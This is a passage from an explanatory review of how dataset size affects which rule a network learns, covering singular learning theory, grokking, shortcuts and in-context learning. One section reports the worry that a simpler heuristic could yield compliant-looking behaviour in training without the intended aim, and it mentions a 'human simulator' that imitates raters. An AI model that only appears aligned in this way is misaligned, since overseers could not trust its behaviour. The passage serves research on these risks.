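so they keep growing although the data never contradict either rule.

Suppose position's λ is lower than shape's by 2, but the prior favours shape by a million to one. At 1,000 examples, n² is a million, so the odds are even. At 10,000, they are 100 to 1 in favour of position. The added data reverses the prior's preference even though no example distinguishes the two rules. This happens because each new picture eliminates imperfect versions of both rules, but a larger share of the versions of shape, which needs more precise weights.

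This switch is more gradual than the earlier ones. With Δλ = 2, the dataset has to grow ninefold, from about 333 to 3,000, to move the odds from 9:1 in favor of shape to 9:1 in favor of position. With Δλ = 50, it would have to grow by only about 9%.

In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) apply the same idea to computer programs. They study Turing machines, simple abstract computers controlled by a table of instructions. To make the space of programs continuous, they let the machine misread each entry in the table with some probability. Two programs that answer every training input correctly fit equally well, even if they disagree on inputs that never occur in training. As the data grow, the posterior shifts towards the one with the lower λ.

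A program's λ depends on how its answers change when the machine misreads its instructions, and therefore on how the program works internally. Murfet and Troiani show that built-in error correction, for example, puts an upper limit on λ. They caution that the lower-order terms may also matter significantly for programs. They also point out that a simple program that is usually right can beat fully correct programs at small to moderate n.

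If raters never make mistakes, the same reasoning applies to the direct translator and the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe. More data would move a Bayesian learner towards whichever has the lower λ. That helps developers only if the direct translator has the lower λ.

### The case for worrying about simple solutions

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the formula to argue that good training data may not be enough for *alignment*, getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Suppose developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together determine one way to behave, and this aligned behaviour fits the training data best. A solution that handles all the edge cases and moral distinctions is complex. A simpler heuristic might produce compliant behaviour on most training inputs without giving the system the intended aim. While n/ln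 n is below Δλ/ΔL, a Bayesian learner prefers the heuristic, even though the specification contains no mistakes.

The switch could require a lot of data. If the aligned solution's λ were 1,000 higher than the heuristic's and one example in 10,000 distinguished the two, with the same loss gap of 2, the switch would need about 92 million examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also warn that developers who compress a model to run on a phone or a robot usually give up some accuracy for lower complexity, which could make the problem worse.

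The argument assumes that the intended rule has the higher λ and also fits better. Other combinations lead to different results (ignoring the constants):

| | Intended rule has higher λ | Intended rule has lower λ |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule fits better | Switch from spurious to intended | Intended at every size |
| Equal fit | Odds shift towards spurious | Odds shift towards intended |
| Spurious rule fits better | Spurious at every size | Switch from intended to spurious |

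Predictable rater errors can make the intended rule fit the data worse than another rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume a perfect specification, so they show that a problem can remain even after developers fix every such error. More data eventually solves this remaining problem, at least for a Bayesian learner.

### Is the aligned solution the more complex one?

λ measures how precisely a particular network's weights have to be set. Edge cases make a rule longer to write down, but they don't necessarily raise λ. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize well, because that depends on how weight settings map to functions. Skalse gives the example of a machine that learns polynomials, in which each coefficient is a product of weights, with one weight for the constant term and five for the x⁴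 term. The way the coefficients are built from weights therefore influences which functions count as simple.

Defenders of the theory replied that the example is artificial. One accepted that a designer could build a machine in which x² has a lower λ than the zero function, but said this doesn't contradict the theory, because λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter setting in a given model. Neural networks also have redundancies that depend on the function, and simpler functions have more of them. For example, if two neighbouring straight pieces of a network's output line up, the point where they join can move without changing the output. Skalse thought that simpler functions probably do have more redundancies in neural networks, but that this doesn't follow from the mathematics in general.

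In his reply, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré disputes the criticism that the theory ignores the prior and the map from weights to functions. Both affect λ, as does the data distribution. This answers the criticism, but it also means that λ can't be determined from a description of the behaviour alone. A rule that sounds complicated could have a low λ in a network whose design suits it.

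In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) partly linked λ to description length. They proved that, for a broad class of Bayesian models, a standard measure of how briefly a program can encode the data is at most nL + λ ln n, minus a smaller term and up to a constant. A low λ therefore guarantees a short encoding if the fit is good. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that a rule with a long description has a high λ.

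The claim that alignment needs the higher λ is, for now, a plausible guess. Researchers could try to test it by measuring λ for aligned and misaligned versions of a model. Furman and Lau showed that a sampling method recovers the known values of λ in networks with up to 100 million weights, but these were linear networks, which only multiply matrices together. At the time, no one had calculated the exact λ of a deep nonlinear network, so the method couldn't be checked on one.

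### Does the formula hold for large networks?

The formula becomes accurate as n grows while the network stays the same size. Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that a realistic network may never get enough data for the formula to be accurate. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. Skalse makes the related point that generalization is puzzling only when data are scarce compared with what the network can express.

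One of Vaintrob's examples is learning a weight matrix as the product of two smaller ones. The matrix consists of components of different strengths. A component with a strength of exactly zero lowers λ, because many weight settings produce it. One with a strength of 0.01 can't be distinguished from zero until n is well above 10,000, after which the learner has to fit it. The formula works if there is a wide gap between strong components and absent ones. In trained networks, the strengths usually fall off gradually, so new components keep becoming detectable as the dataset grows. Vaintrob reports that in this case even the formula's growth rate for the free energy is wrong.

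A second example is a network that learns to add numbers on a clock face. A different theory, confirmed by experiments, shows that each neuron's weights behave like random draws from a fixed distribution, so the free energy depends on this distribution rather than on the neighbourhood of one best solution.

Vaintrob accepts that a Bayesian learner trades fit against the number of available settings, and values the field's measurements, but objects to assuming that the penalty grows as a fixed λ times ln n. If the penalty grows differently, the learner can still switch rules, but n/ln n = Δλ/ΔL would give the wrong dataset size for the switch.

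### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Foré concedes that developers usually train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that training does not necessarily find the most probable weights under the posterior.

Chen and colleagues also trained the polygon network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples, a size at which the posterior clearly favours the 6-gon. Some runs that started near four-sided arrangements reached the 5-gon, but the researchers never saw one move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the best-tested switch in the Bayesian theory. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. A barrier of high loss between the two solutions could have this effect.

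The runs did resemble Bayesian learning in another way. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at polygon solutions, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. Chen and colleagues propose that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some dataset size. They call this the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Their calculations supported it for most of the moves they observed and were inconclusive for two. However, a switch in the posterior need not appear in training. Each run also used a fixed amount of data, so the steps show the effect of more training, not more data.

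Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a similar pattern in transformers trained on in-context regression, which approached a solution with a lower λ before moving to one with a higher λ. Louis (2024) offers a broader reason to expect a resemblance. The hypothesis is that a network prefers some functions mainly because more weight settings produce them, and that the training method has only a secondary effect. Levine also notes that other researchers have derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule.

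In the XOR network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, the shortcut's head start in training depended on the size of the starting weights and of the training batches. Neither appears in Watanabe's formula, which is evidence against a close resemblance between network training and Bayesian learning.

If gradient descent doesn't follow the posterior, the worry about simple misaligned solutions remains. Training might find the aligned solution with less data than the formula requires, or it might settle in the heuristic and stay there after the dataset has passed the critical size, as the polygon network stayed in the 5-gon. In that second case, developers would have to change how they train as well as collect more data.

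In September 2026, Levine still listed the connection between Watanabe's theorem and gradient descent as an open problem, under the name "opposing staircases". The name refers to the loss stepping down while complexity steps up. Levine suggests starting with deep linear networks, where mathematicians can already describe the whole course of training. Even there, the usual definition of λ doesn't apply at the plateaus, because the loss can still decrease from them. The task is to find a suitable replacement and prove or disprove that it rises as the loss falls.

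Another problem on Levine's list directly concerns which rule training selects. An agent in a video game learns to collect a coin that is almost always at the right-hand end of the level, so "move right" and "go to the coin" usually lead to the same behavior. In a fraction ε of training episodes, the coin is somewhere else. The problem is to calculate the probability that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent moves right when the two rules conflict. For linear models, the answer is known and depends on how the game encodes its inputs. For two-layer networks of finite width, the problem was open for every value of ε, even with only two hidden units.

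## Do trained networks have a critical dataset size for leaving memorization?

The polygon network never switched to its better solution under gradient descent, but networks trained on simple arithmetic do. They first memorize the answers to their training examples and much later learn the rule behind them, a delay called *grokking*. The memorized table is a rival solution that fits the training data perfectly, and the amount the network must memorize changes with the size of the dataset. The table is not a spurious rule, however, because it gives no useful answers outside the training set.

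The usual task is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Researchers train a small transformer on some of them, over and over, and test it on the rest. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in which the network answered every training pair correctly by step 200. Its test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and it did well on new pairs by step 6,000.

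### Why memorization costs more as data grow

Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between two *circuits*, or mechanisms, inside the same network. One stores the training answers. The other turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the result, an algorithm Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found in such networks.

Once a network gets every training answer right, its loss still falls if it becomes more confident, which takes larger weights. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights much like the ridge penalty, discourages this growth. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights, so training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

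Generalization is delayed if the rule is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training adjusted only the strength of each table. When the rule was both more efficient and slower to learn, test loss fell late. When the two tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell together with training loss. When the rule was less efficient, the simulated network never generalized.

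When a developer adds one more training example, a network that uses the rule already gives the right answer, so its weights can stay as they are. A network that memorizes has to store the new answer, which takes larger weights. The rule therefore needs weights of the same size however large the dataset is, while memorization needs larger weights as the dataset grows. With fewer than five examples, for instance, memorization probably needs smaller weights than the rule. Somewhere above that, the two need weights of equal size, and Varma and colleagues call this point the critical dataset size. It shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, which affects the rule and memorization alike.

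This trade-off differs from the one in Watanabe's free-energy formula, because the formula compares fixed solutions and a memorized table has to change with every new example.

Varma and colleagues measured how large a network's weights must be to reach a given confidence by memorizing and by using the rule. To get networks that could only memorize, they trained on random answers. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that the angle calculation produced over 95% of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but the rule-following networks did not. The required weight size also varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some that used the rule.

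### Losing a rule that the network had learned

If a network trained from scratch on a small dataset fails to generalize, it may never have found the rule. Varma and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with networks that had already learned the angle calculation from all 12,769 pairs. They then continued training each network on a small random subset of the pairs. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each.

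The rule still fit every remaining example, and training accuracy stayed at 100%. But networks trained on the smallest subsets lost the rule, and their accuracy on other pairs fell to nearly zero. Accuracy stayed high on the largest subsets, which shows that the extra training alone didn't cause the loss. The drop came at almost the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking* and found it in nine other tasks involving modular arithmetic or permutations.

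Networks often forget old skills when trained on new material, but here the training data was just a smaller part of the original set, with nothing new added. This is good evidence that the amount of data can determine which solution a trained network settles into, at least when one of the solutions is memorization.

### A steep change, but perhaps not a jump

Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that settled between the two solutions. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six finished with clear partial generalization, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Others plateaued before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million passes through the data before it reached 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training eventually produced a more efficient version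 of the rule circuit, and that many of the unfinished runs would have improved with more time.

A simplified model in the paper allows either a mixture or a takeover. In this model, running a circuit at strength s incurs a weight penalty of

P²s^(2/κ),

where P is the circuit's weight at a strength of 1 and κ describes how fast the output grows when all the weights are scaled up. Suppose both circuits have P = 1 and their strengths must add up to 1. If κ is 1, using one circuit alone costs 1, while using each at half strength costs 0.5, so the best solution is a mixture. If κ is 4, one circuit alone still costs 1, but an even mixture costs about 1.41, so one circuit takes over. In general, a κ below 2 gives a mixture that shifts gradually as memorization becomes more expensive, and a κ above 2 gives a jump at the critical size.

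The experiments look more like a mixture. In the networks that had already learned the rule, final test accuracy varied smoothly with the size of the subset. Varma and colleagues call the steep drop in accuracy a phase transition, but by the definitions used for water it could equally be a crossover.

The threshold also depends on where training starts. Networks that started with the rule ended at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. The networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch on datasets of the same size, so training from scratch had missed a better solution, much as message passing gets stuck in the binary perceptron. A dataset large enough for a network to keep a rule may be too small for the network to learn it in a reasonable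 time. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

Their account also doesn't fully explain why grokking can occur without weight decay, though more slowly. They can only speculate that gradient descent itself also tends toward efficient circuits. The account further assumes that no circuits lie between pure memorization and the full rule. They expect a language model, which needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, to have many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies, which would make the threshold less sharp.

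### A calculation that does give a jump

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* derives a first-order transition for networks trained with random noise until they reach the Bayesian posterior. In its first model, the network learns from a teacher whose output is a linear function of the inputs plus a cubic correction. At first, no neuron in the network favours the teacher's direction, and the network learns mainly the linear part. At the transition, a second minimum appears, where a neuron's weights line up with the teacher's. Some neurons move to this minimum, and the network begins to learn the cubic part.

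The transition depends on a single combination of settings,

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, σ² the training noise and σₐ² the prior variance that sets the size of the output weights. For the paper's main example, the critical value of u is about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden units, the transition comes at a noise level of about 0.18.

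In this theory, examples and noise matter only through the ratio n/σ². A network trained at a noise level of 0.3 should therefore make the same transition at 5,000 examples. The researchers lowered the noise in their main experiments instead of adding data to test this. In a further experiment, they kept 600 examples and cut the number of hidden units from 2,800 to 700. Their second model, for clock-face addition, trains on every possible pair, so it has no unseen pairs to generalize to.

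The calculation also replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, so training and test performance can't differ and the network can't memorize. The solution replaced at the jump is a network that has missed a feature of the teacher, rather than one that has memorized its training data. The experiment with 600 examples partly addresses this limitation, because training and test loss can differ there. Its narrowest networks showed both the second minimum and a delayed drop in test loss, which supports a connection between first-order transitions and grokking. But the experiment doesn't measure a critical dataset size for leaving memorization.

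### From arithmetic to text

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) varied the dataset size directly and included ordinary text. Their models were one-layer transformers trained from scratch, far smaller and simpler than the language models in everyday use.

Models trained on clock-face addition showed a fairly distinct threshold in dataset size. With 1,000 or 1,500 training pairs, test accuracy stayed below 50%. At the critical size, the model memorized its pairs within 500 steps but took about 3,500 to generalize. With still more data, it generalized in about 500 steps, so the delay disappeared.

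Zhu and colleagues had to induce grokking in text models, which don't normally show it. They took a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, made its starting weights ten times larger than usual, and kept weight decay weak. The model memorized its training reviews but did no better than chance on new ones until, after about 350,000 steps, its test accuracy jumped to about 87%. That jump happened during training on a fixed dataset, whereas across different dataset sizes, test accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to about 80%. On a larger set of business reviews, cutting about 350,000 training examples to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%.

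Zhu and colleagues speculate that the change is smoother because text datasets are larger and language needs messier internal representations than addition. They define the critical size as the smallest dataset at which a model reaches its final test accuracy, while Varma and colleagues define it as the size at which two circuits are equally efficient. Zhu and colleagues' definition makes a critical size easy to find, because any rising accuracy curve crosses a chosen level somewhere, whether or not the model has changed mechanism. The text experiments therefore show that more data improves generalization, but they give little evidence of a threshold.

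Larger models needed more data in these experiments. As the researchers widened the film-review model's layers from 16 to 256 units, it needed a larger share of the dataset to reach 80% accuracy. Larger language models usually do better on the same data, and Zhu and colleagues think their restrictive training setup may explain the difference.

### How long the switch takes

A dataset can be large enough for the rule to win and still require more training than a developer can afford. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured this on clock-face addition and division, using networks with two hidden layers. Of 384 combinations of settings, 297 led to grokking within 150,000 steps. Among those, the number of steps before generalization was roughly proportional to

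D^−2.04 × H^−0.27,

where D is the share of all possible examples in the training set and H is the width of the network. Doubling the data made the switch about four times faster, and doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times faster. The full formula, which also includes the learning rate and weight decay, accounts for 73% of the variation.

A power law gives a finite switching time for any dataset, however small, so it has no threshold. But Kataria's smallest training sets contained 30% of the examples, or about 3,800 pairs for addition, well above the range where Varma and colleagues saw partial generalization. At 1,500 pairs, the formula would predict a switch only about seven times slower than at 3,800, whereas the transformers that Varma and colleagues trained on about 1,500 pairs could take millions of steps. The two kinds of network differ, but the comparison suggests that the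 power law stops holding as the dataset approaches the critical size.

Kataria reports a sharp boundary in weight decay rather than dataset size. Fewer than 60% of runs generalized at a weight decay of 0.1, compared with more than 95% at 1.0. Some of the runs that didn't generalize may only have needed more than the 150,000 steps allowed, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that the critical dataset size is independent of weight decay.

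More data doesn't always speed up the switch. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small transformers to fill in a table that scores how well two short strings of DNA letters match. The models reached high accuracy on new strings in the fewest weight updates at an intermediate dataset size. Larger datasets needed more updates but fewer passes through the data, since each update used the same number of examples. Direct multiplication of three-digit numbers showed no such slowdown.

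To see how memorization contributed, So and colleagues attached four random bits to each answer. No rule can predict these bits, so the models had to memorize them, which took longer on larger datasets. On large datasets, the models learned the whole 36-entry table before the four bits. This agrees with the efficiency account, though the experiment measures how much training time memorization takes, not how much weight it requires.

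A second experiment suggests that more data can also slow learning. In work by So and colleagues, models trained on rows of 20 cells that again followed the XOR rule, with each cell switching on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on. In a small sample, one neighbour will usually correlate with the result by chance. These accidental correlations seem to help training get started, and they fade as the sample grows. When the researchers removed them from the first update of the cells in a dataset of 2,000 rows, models took longer on average to fit the training data. When they deliberately added similar correlations, models learned the rule faster, even though the test rows were unchanged. Both changes also altered other properties of the rows, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

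If the number of updates is fixed, a model could therefore learn the rule on a medium dataset but not yet have learned it on a larger one, even though the same solution is best for both.

### Does complexity fall when a network groks?

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, propose that the rule replaces memorization because it has a lower learning coefficient, λ. Their theory addresses which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. To study when gradient descent moves from one solution to the other, they tracked λ in networks trained on a fixed amount of data.

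In 100 runs of addition on a 53-hour clock, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. The estimate requires only the training data, so a developer could in principle detect the switch without a test set.

The calculated values of λ fit this account less well. For 53 hours and 1,024 hidden units, the paper's formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorization. The general formula for a network that has learned the rule gives a higher value, about 80,900. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorization range counts only the last layer's weights and holds the first layer fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that the value for the learned rule would be lower if many neurons duplicated one another. But they found that the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width, which they take as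 evidence that the extra neurons aren't simply redundant. So the measured fall in λ supports their account, but the formulas don't yet explain it. The experiments also kept the dataset size fixed, so they didn't test whether λ predicts a critical size.

### Do shortcuts also need larger weights?

If shortcuts were as costly as memorized tables, weight decay would push networks out of them too. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, build a theory on this idea. They assume that a shortcut needs larger weights than the solution based on real features. Weight decay then shrinks the weights by a constant fraction per step until the network leaves the shortcut. The predicted delay is proportional to

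log(V_shortcut / V_real) / (learning rate × weight decay),

where each V is the sum of the squared weights in that solution. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

One test of this used small photographs from ten classes, each with a border whose colour usually matched the class. The delay did not follow the formula, and stronger weight decay did not make the networks rely more on the pictures. When borders matched the class 95% of the time, accuracy on pictures without borders was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with an intermediate amount and 26–44% with the strongest. On photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds, the weights shrank as predicted, but the network did not stop using the background as a shortcut.

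The share of distinguishing examples had a much larger effect. Accuracy without borders was 78% when the border matched the correct answer half the time, 75% when it matched 80% of the time, and 10%, no better than guessing, when it always matched. Like every other shortcut comparison in the study that changed the data, these runs changed its composition but not its amount.

The theory's main assumption is also doubtful. Truong and Truong argue that a shortcut concentrates its predictive power in a few large weights, but they treat it as the solution with the smaller weights when they explain why training finds it first. A border colour is a simple signal, and a network may well need less weight to use it than to recognize a horse.

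Even where a shortcut takes more resources to implement than the intended rule, it doesn't need more as the dataset grows, as memorization does, because it already gives the right answer to every new example on which the two rules agree. If the training data contain no examples that distinguish the rules, the resources each one needs stay constant, so more data can't change which rule needs fewer. More data can only make the network favor that rule over memorization.

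Each distinguishing example adds an exception that a model using the shortcut must memorize. Suppose the intended rule has a weight penalty of 100, the shortcut has a penalty of 60, and each memorized exception adds 0.1. The intended rule then has the lower total penalty once there are more than 400 exceptions. Reaching 400 takes 80,000 training examples if one in 200 is distinguishing, and four million if one in 10,000 is. Varma and colleagues measured the penalty for memorizing whole datasets, not lists of exceptions to a rule, so the penalty per exception in a real network could be quite different and might not stay constant.

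## Does more data change the choice between two rules that both generalize?

An ordinary test can show that a network has replaced a memorized table with a rule, but not whether that rule is the intended one or a shortcut. To find out, researchers have used test examples where the two rules give different results. They have done this with language models, networks that solve problems from examples in a prompt, and agents that play simple video games, but few of these experiments changed only the number of training examples.

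### Grammar or surface features

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict words in a large body of ordinary text. In *fine-tuning*, it trains further on a smaller labelled dataset for a particular task. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether more pretraining changes the rule a model learns in fine-tuning.

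The researchers used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They pretrained 12 versions from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, whose training text they estimated at 30 billion words. Then they fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two groups that differed in two ways. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". A model could learn the grammatical rule about the verb or the surface rule about "the" and "a". Pairing four grammatical features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks.

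When the fine-tuning data had no examples that distinguished the two rules, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the 30-billion-word model followed the grammatical rule with some regularity, and it still often used the surface rule. When the label perfectly matched the presence of the word "the", this model usually ignored "the" and followed the grammatical feature, which no other model did. The results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length from the start but strongly favored capitalization.

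The models with less pretraining also had the grammatical knowledge. When only the grammatical feature predicted the label, most of them learned it almost perfectly, although two of the four features required about 100 million words of pretraining. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, measured how well the same models encode a wider range of linguistic features. According to their fitted curve, the models made 90% of the possible improvement within the first 20 million words. The models regularly preferred to use grammar only somewhere above a billion words, at least 50 times as much text.

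A few examples that distinguish between the two rules could make up for less pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 fine-tuning sentences with sentences for which only the grammatical rule gave the right label.

| Words of pretraining | Distinguishing sentences needed for grammar to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached with 100 |
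| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the switch with none |

Warstadt and colleagues call this switch a phase transition, but it happens as the share of distinguishing examples in fine-tuning rises, not as pretraining grows. They tested only four shares, so the change could equally be steep but gradual. The evidence on pretraining is even sparser, with no model trained on between 1 billion and 30 billion words, so the preference for grammar could have appeared suddenly or built up gradually between those sizes.

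The extra data was added in earlier training, while the fine-tuning set stayed the same size. The extra data changed the weights from which fine-tuning started, somewhat as a different prior would for a Bayesian learner. The four smaller datasets all had about the same proportions of Wikipedia articles and self-published books, but the public model was also trained on news and web pages, so the clearest change in preference coincides with a change in the mixture. The weaker trend between 1 million and 1 billion words doesn't have that problem, but differences in network size may have contributed to it, because the researchers allowed smaller networks for the smaller datasets to limit overfitting.

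### Word order or sentence structure

To turn "The dog who can't swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front and gets "Will the dog who can't swim bark?" This rule depends on the structure of the sentence. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Can't the dog who swim will bark?" Both rules give the right answer for "The dog will chase the cats who can't swim." Researchers train networks only on questions where the two rules agree, then test them on questions where they differ.

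*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers trained this way prefer the word-order rule. It attributes the grammatical success of large language models mainly to their massive training sets, which would make the amount of data decisive. Later experiments obtained the structural rule without enlarging the dataset. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Murty and colleagues in which transformers switched to the structural rule because they were trained far beyond the point of perfect training accuracy.

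Ahuja and colleagues varied the training objective. For the question task, they always used 100,000 examples, half of them questions and half statements that the network only had to copy. Networks often failed to learn the structural rule when training counted errors only on the output. When training counted errors on every word, including those in the input sentence, networks learned the rule consistently across five tasks. The same number of examples could therefore lead to either rule, depending on the training objective.

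The two rules also coexisted inside a single network. By removing selected attention heads, the researchers found one subnetwork that followed structure and another that followed word order, even late in training. Adding examples that distinguished the two rules made the competing subnetwork disappear. To explain the usual preference for structure, the researchers scored grammars on simplicity and fit to the data, the same kind of trade-off as in Watanabe's formula. The structural grammar generally scored better. It scored worse on one dataset, and the transformers did not learn the structural rule from that dataset.

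Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the choice of rule to the sentences that networks were trained to copy. Some of these have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog who can't swim will bark." Without any such sentences, none of 50 networks with different random starts learned the structural rule. When all the sentences for copying were of this kind, the networks strongly favoured the structural rule. The network never has to turn these sentences into questions, so they aren't distinguishing examples. But keeping track of which verb belongs to which subject helps a network that has to predict each word, which may be why the training objective mattered so much in the experiments by Ahuja and colleagues.

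Qin and colleagues then tried five mixtures of sentences for copying, each with 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements. In some runs, accuracy on the distinguishing test questions kept rising and falling during training. The stable runs all finished at either 0% or 100%. When about a tenth of the data favoured word order, networks trained on the same data learned different rules depending on their random start. An average over the 50 runs could change smoothly with the mixture even though each stable network had learned only one rule.

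The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Networks memorized particular patterns when the data had few distinct structures, settled on a general rule when it had many, and were unstable in between. In a related task about verb endings, the researchers kept the number of sentences fixed and raised the share with an interrupting clause from 5%. Most runs followed sentence structure once the share was around half. All of these results come from changing the composition of the data.

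The order of the data may matter as well, and a word count doesn't measure it. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites a finding by Mueller and Linzen that models learn structural rules more readily if pretraining starts with simple language, such as speech to children.

### Recalling old tasks or solving new ones

A language model can often work out a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. For example, given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) followed by the number 5, a capable model answers 15. To study how this ability develops, researchers train small transformers on prompts like this one, each generated by one of a fixed set of hidden formulas, or tasks.

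A model can solve such prompts by working out which of its training tasks the examples came from and applying that task's formula, or by fitting a new formula to the examples, for instance with ridge regression. Both methods work on prompts the model has never seen, so recalling a task differs from memorizing answers. Recall is more accurate on the training tasks because it needs fewer examples to identify the formula, but only fitting a new formula works on new tasks.

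In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total at 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like a model that recalls its training tasks. A small transformer switched to the general method at about 2,900 tasks. Above that, its learning curves resembled those of a model trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. It gave up some accuracy on its training tasks but could solve new ones. Because the total was fixed, more tasks also meant fewer prompts for each, about two million with 64 tasks and 44,000 with 2,900.

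Even many tasks may not be enough if they are all alike. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, represented each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space and drew the training tasks from a cone around one central direction. When the cone extended less than about 120° from its centre, the model failed on tasks well outside it. With wider cones, the model did about equally well in every direction, including ones it had never trained on. With noisy answers, this change came at about 135°.

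Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models with different combinations of cone width and number of tasks. With too few tasks, models failed on new tasks even inside the cone. With more tasks but a narrow cone, they succeeded inside it and failed outside. To succeed everywhere, they needed both a wide cone and enough tasks. The trained transformers could give the right formula for tasks far outside the cone, which a Bayesian learner that assumed every task came from the cone could never do. Their success therefore came from not fitting the training distribution optimally.

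### More training can bring recall back

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained at intermediate task diversity can first behave like ridge regression, the general method, and later specialize in their training tasks. They attribute this shift to a changing balance between loss and complexity, and tracked the learning coefficient λ during training to check that explanation.

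Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into a formula for the odds between the two methods. The logarithm of the odds in favour of recall is

γN^(1−a)ΔL − C.

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower recall's loss is than the general method's on the training tasks, and C is the penalty for recall's greater complexity, since it has to store every task. The constants γ and a, and a third that helps determine C, come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Early in training, C dominates and the model uses the general method. As N grows, recall's better fit eventually outweighs the penalty.

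The advantage of a better fit grows in proportion to the number of examples in Watanabe's formula, but more slowly here. If a were 0.5, doubling C would make the switch take four times as many steps. Adding tasks raises C, so it can delay the return of recall disproportionately. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a task where the model estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. The correlation between the predicted odds and the networks' measured behaviour was at least 0.98 across that task, linear regression and a classification task.

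Each training step used newly generated prompts, so longer training also meant more examples from an unchanged source. This is one of the few cases where a trained network changes rule as it sees more data of the same kind, and it changes towards recall, which fails on new tasks. The comparison of error rates predicts this direction, because recall, like the shortcut in Li's model, fits the training distribution better and so is favoured by more evidence. However, the shortcut in Li's model was ahead from the start, whereas here recall's complexity holds it back at first.

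In this account, the change is rapid but gradual, because the network's answer is a weighted average of the two methods' answers and the weights shift smoothly as the odds change. Wurgaft and colleagues call the boundary "crossover-like". They also dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that, with many tasks, further training only brings a transformer closer to the general method. In Wurgaft and colleagues' runs, even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards recall. The drift might never finish, because with enough tasks the two methods give nearly the same answers and ΔL is close to zero.

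Wider networks relied more on recall, and the fitted complexity penalty fell as width increased. Enlarging a network without adding tasks could therefore cause it to use recall instead of the general method.

### A race and a limit on storage

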